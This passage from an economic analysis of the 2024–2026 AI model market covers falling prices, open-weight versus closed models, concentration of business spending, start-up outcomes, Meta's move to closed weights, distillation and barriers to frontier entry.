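Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, gives competition more credit for falling prices. Prices began to fall faster around May 2024, when DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens and OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-4o. DeepSeek later charged $0.55 for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. The timing fits a price war, but Du's test used only 60 price records, and better technology arrived at the same time.

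Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of equal intelligence. Tunguz (2026) calculated a smaller saving for July 2026, when the median open model near the frontier was only about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2. CAISI compared the cost of finishing whole tasks and found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

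Some companies have switched to open-weight models to save money. The chief executive of the software company Kong said open-weight use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive", according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Even so, open models' share of tokens stayed below 30 percent in the data Demirer and colleagues studied. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi took this to mean that customers want more than intelligence from a model. Reliability, support and the trouble of switching are plausible reasons to stay with closed models.

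### Who gets the money

Business spending on AI has become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) put it at $177 billion a year, more than four times the previous year's total. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 69 percent of it, up from 50 percent the year before. Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9.

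Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, which comes out best in these figures. The report combines a September survey of almost 400 US business decision-makers with Menlo's own estimates.

Du found the opposite trend up to early 2026, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Du's index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent. Du calls the result moderately concentrated, but the 2023 US merger guidelines class any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The three API shares in Menlo's figures give an index of at least 2,770 for 2025 and 4,067 for 2026.

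The two sources evidently describe different markets. Du puts DeepSeek's share at 13 percent. In Menlo's figures, all open models account for 4 percent of US businesses' spending on models, and DeepSeek has 15 percent of that, or 0.6 percent of the total. The data Du lists cover prices and models rather than sales, so Menlo's figures are probably the better guide to what US businesses pay for.

Spending understates how much companies use open models. Menlo found that open models' share of the tokens used by US businesses rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Their average price was $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models. At those prices, 19 percent of tokens would account for about 4 percent of spending, so low prices explain nearly all of the gap between the two shares.

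Developers with little revenue have little money for the next training run. Chinese models took 89 percent of US spending on open models, but that was less than 4 percent of total model spending. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had so little computing capacity that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines, which spread it further but left Moonshot with less of the income.

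### What happened to start-ups

New developers could easily enter the market below the frontier. Demirer and colleagues found rapid growth in the number of models, developers and hosting companies, mostly because of open-source newcomers. The leading models also changed often. But they also found that most firms using these models still relied mainly on one, so a newcomer usually has to persuade customers to replace a model they already use.

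Start-ups that rent leading models can grow quickly, but their suppliers may compete with them. Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies took 70 percent of the $34 billion businesses spent on AI coding tools in 2026. Cursor built a popular coding tool on models from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell coding tools of their own. SpaceX then bought Cursor and, as DevOps.com reported in December 2026, renamed its product Grok Build. Cursor shows that an app company can become valuable without first training a frontier model, though Cursor no longer competes independently.

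Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, had come close to the frontier. It has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK. In November Musk admitted that its unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The merger gave xAI a richer parent and may have kept it competing, but a newcomer without such a parent could not take the same route.

Google hired Character.AI's founders in 2024, and the company later faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Once worth over $1 billion, it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported. In December it announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform. The lawsuits were unrelated to rules on frontier training. They show that liability for harm to users, the approach many investors preferred, can also threaten a start-up.

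Three newcomers raised enough money to try to train frontier models:

- Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025. On 15 July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, according to Tunguz.
- Reflection AI raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open-weight frontier models in the United States. The best US open-weight model in December 2026, however, came from Amazon.
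- Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by April 2025. It planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so under that plan it competes for researchers and chips but not for customers.

SB 1047's duties would most plausibly have fallen on these companies. At the prices used earlier, $2 billion would pay for about 14 training runs of 10^26 operations. Compliance costs of $1.5 million to $10 million a year would have been at most 0.5 percent of that funding. The $2 billion was still small compared with the $102.5 billion a year that Menlo estimated the industry was spending on model development.

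### Meta's retreat from open weights

In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Less than two years later, Meta released its Muse Spark model through an API and kept the weights private, according to Epoch AI's records. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Meta apparently planned to offer open versions of its new models "eventually". By then US businesses had largely moved to Chinese open models, and Llama accounted for only 7 percent of their spending on open models, according to Menlo's figures for September.

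Lofgren had warned that liability under SB 1047 would make large companies stop releasing open models. Newsom vetoed the bill, and Meta moved towards closed models anyway. Liability might have pushed it there sooner, but commercial reasons were evidently enough. Khan had warned founders about companies that begin open and close later, and start-ups that relied on Llama were in that position.

Other developers became more open. The Chinese search company Baidu began publishing model weights after R1's success. Amazon, which can also earn money from hosting open models, released the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026.

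### Distillation

Open models may have kept up partly by learning from the leaders. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation works like this:

1. A developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions.
2. It collects the answers, sometimes with the steps of reasoning.
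3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

Distillation can be very cheap. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, according to Epoch AI. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $40,000. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $1 million at the same price.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer match a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. Leading labs often have at least a tenfold advantage in computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Distillation also works less well when the student model is much smaller. On the AIME mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored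 28.9 percent.

An unnamed US official told Reuters in November 2026 that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's estimate that distillation would close only part of the gap fits the second view better. Chinese developers have also invented their own methods, which US labs can copy when the developers publish them.

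If distillation matters this much, open models depend more on the leading firms than their benchmark scores suggest. They can hold down the price of abilities that the leaders already sell, but a developer that trains its model mostly on Claude's outputs can't easily surpass Claude. If Anthropic offered its best model only to selected customers, its rivals would have less to train on.

Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models to build competitors. A US start-up that obeys those terms gives up a shortcut that Chinese rivals allegedly take. A crackdown on distillation would remove that disadvantage and protect the leading firms' investment, which may encourage them to keep building expensive models. It would also make it harder for everyone to catch up and could raise prices for companies that rely on cheap open models.

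### Why the leading group stayed small

The group of frontier firms was small before the 2024 debate and stayed small without a US licensing statute, so other barriers must matter a great deal. The most obvious is computing power, and another is hiring researchers. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leading labs can also use their best models to speed up their research, which may widen the gap.

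Computing power alone is not enough to keep a firm ahead. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 and OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with about an eighth of the estimated compute. Z.ai built what was probably the best open-weight model of June 2026 after earning just $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI.

None of this shows that safety regulation is harmless to competition. The United States did not try a strict statute, so the effects of one cannot be judged from its experience. Some founders or investors may have stayed away because they expected heavier rules, and they would not appear in market-share figures. The federal government's interventions from June 2026 are also too recent to have had much effect on who entered the market.

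Since August 2023, China has required many providers of public AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These checks evidently did not prevent entry, and Chinese developers still came closer to the US leaders than any others outside the United States. But the checks focus largely on political content, and the Chinese government also wants its own AI companies to succeed, so an American licensing agency might treat newcomers quite differently.
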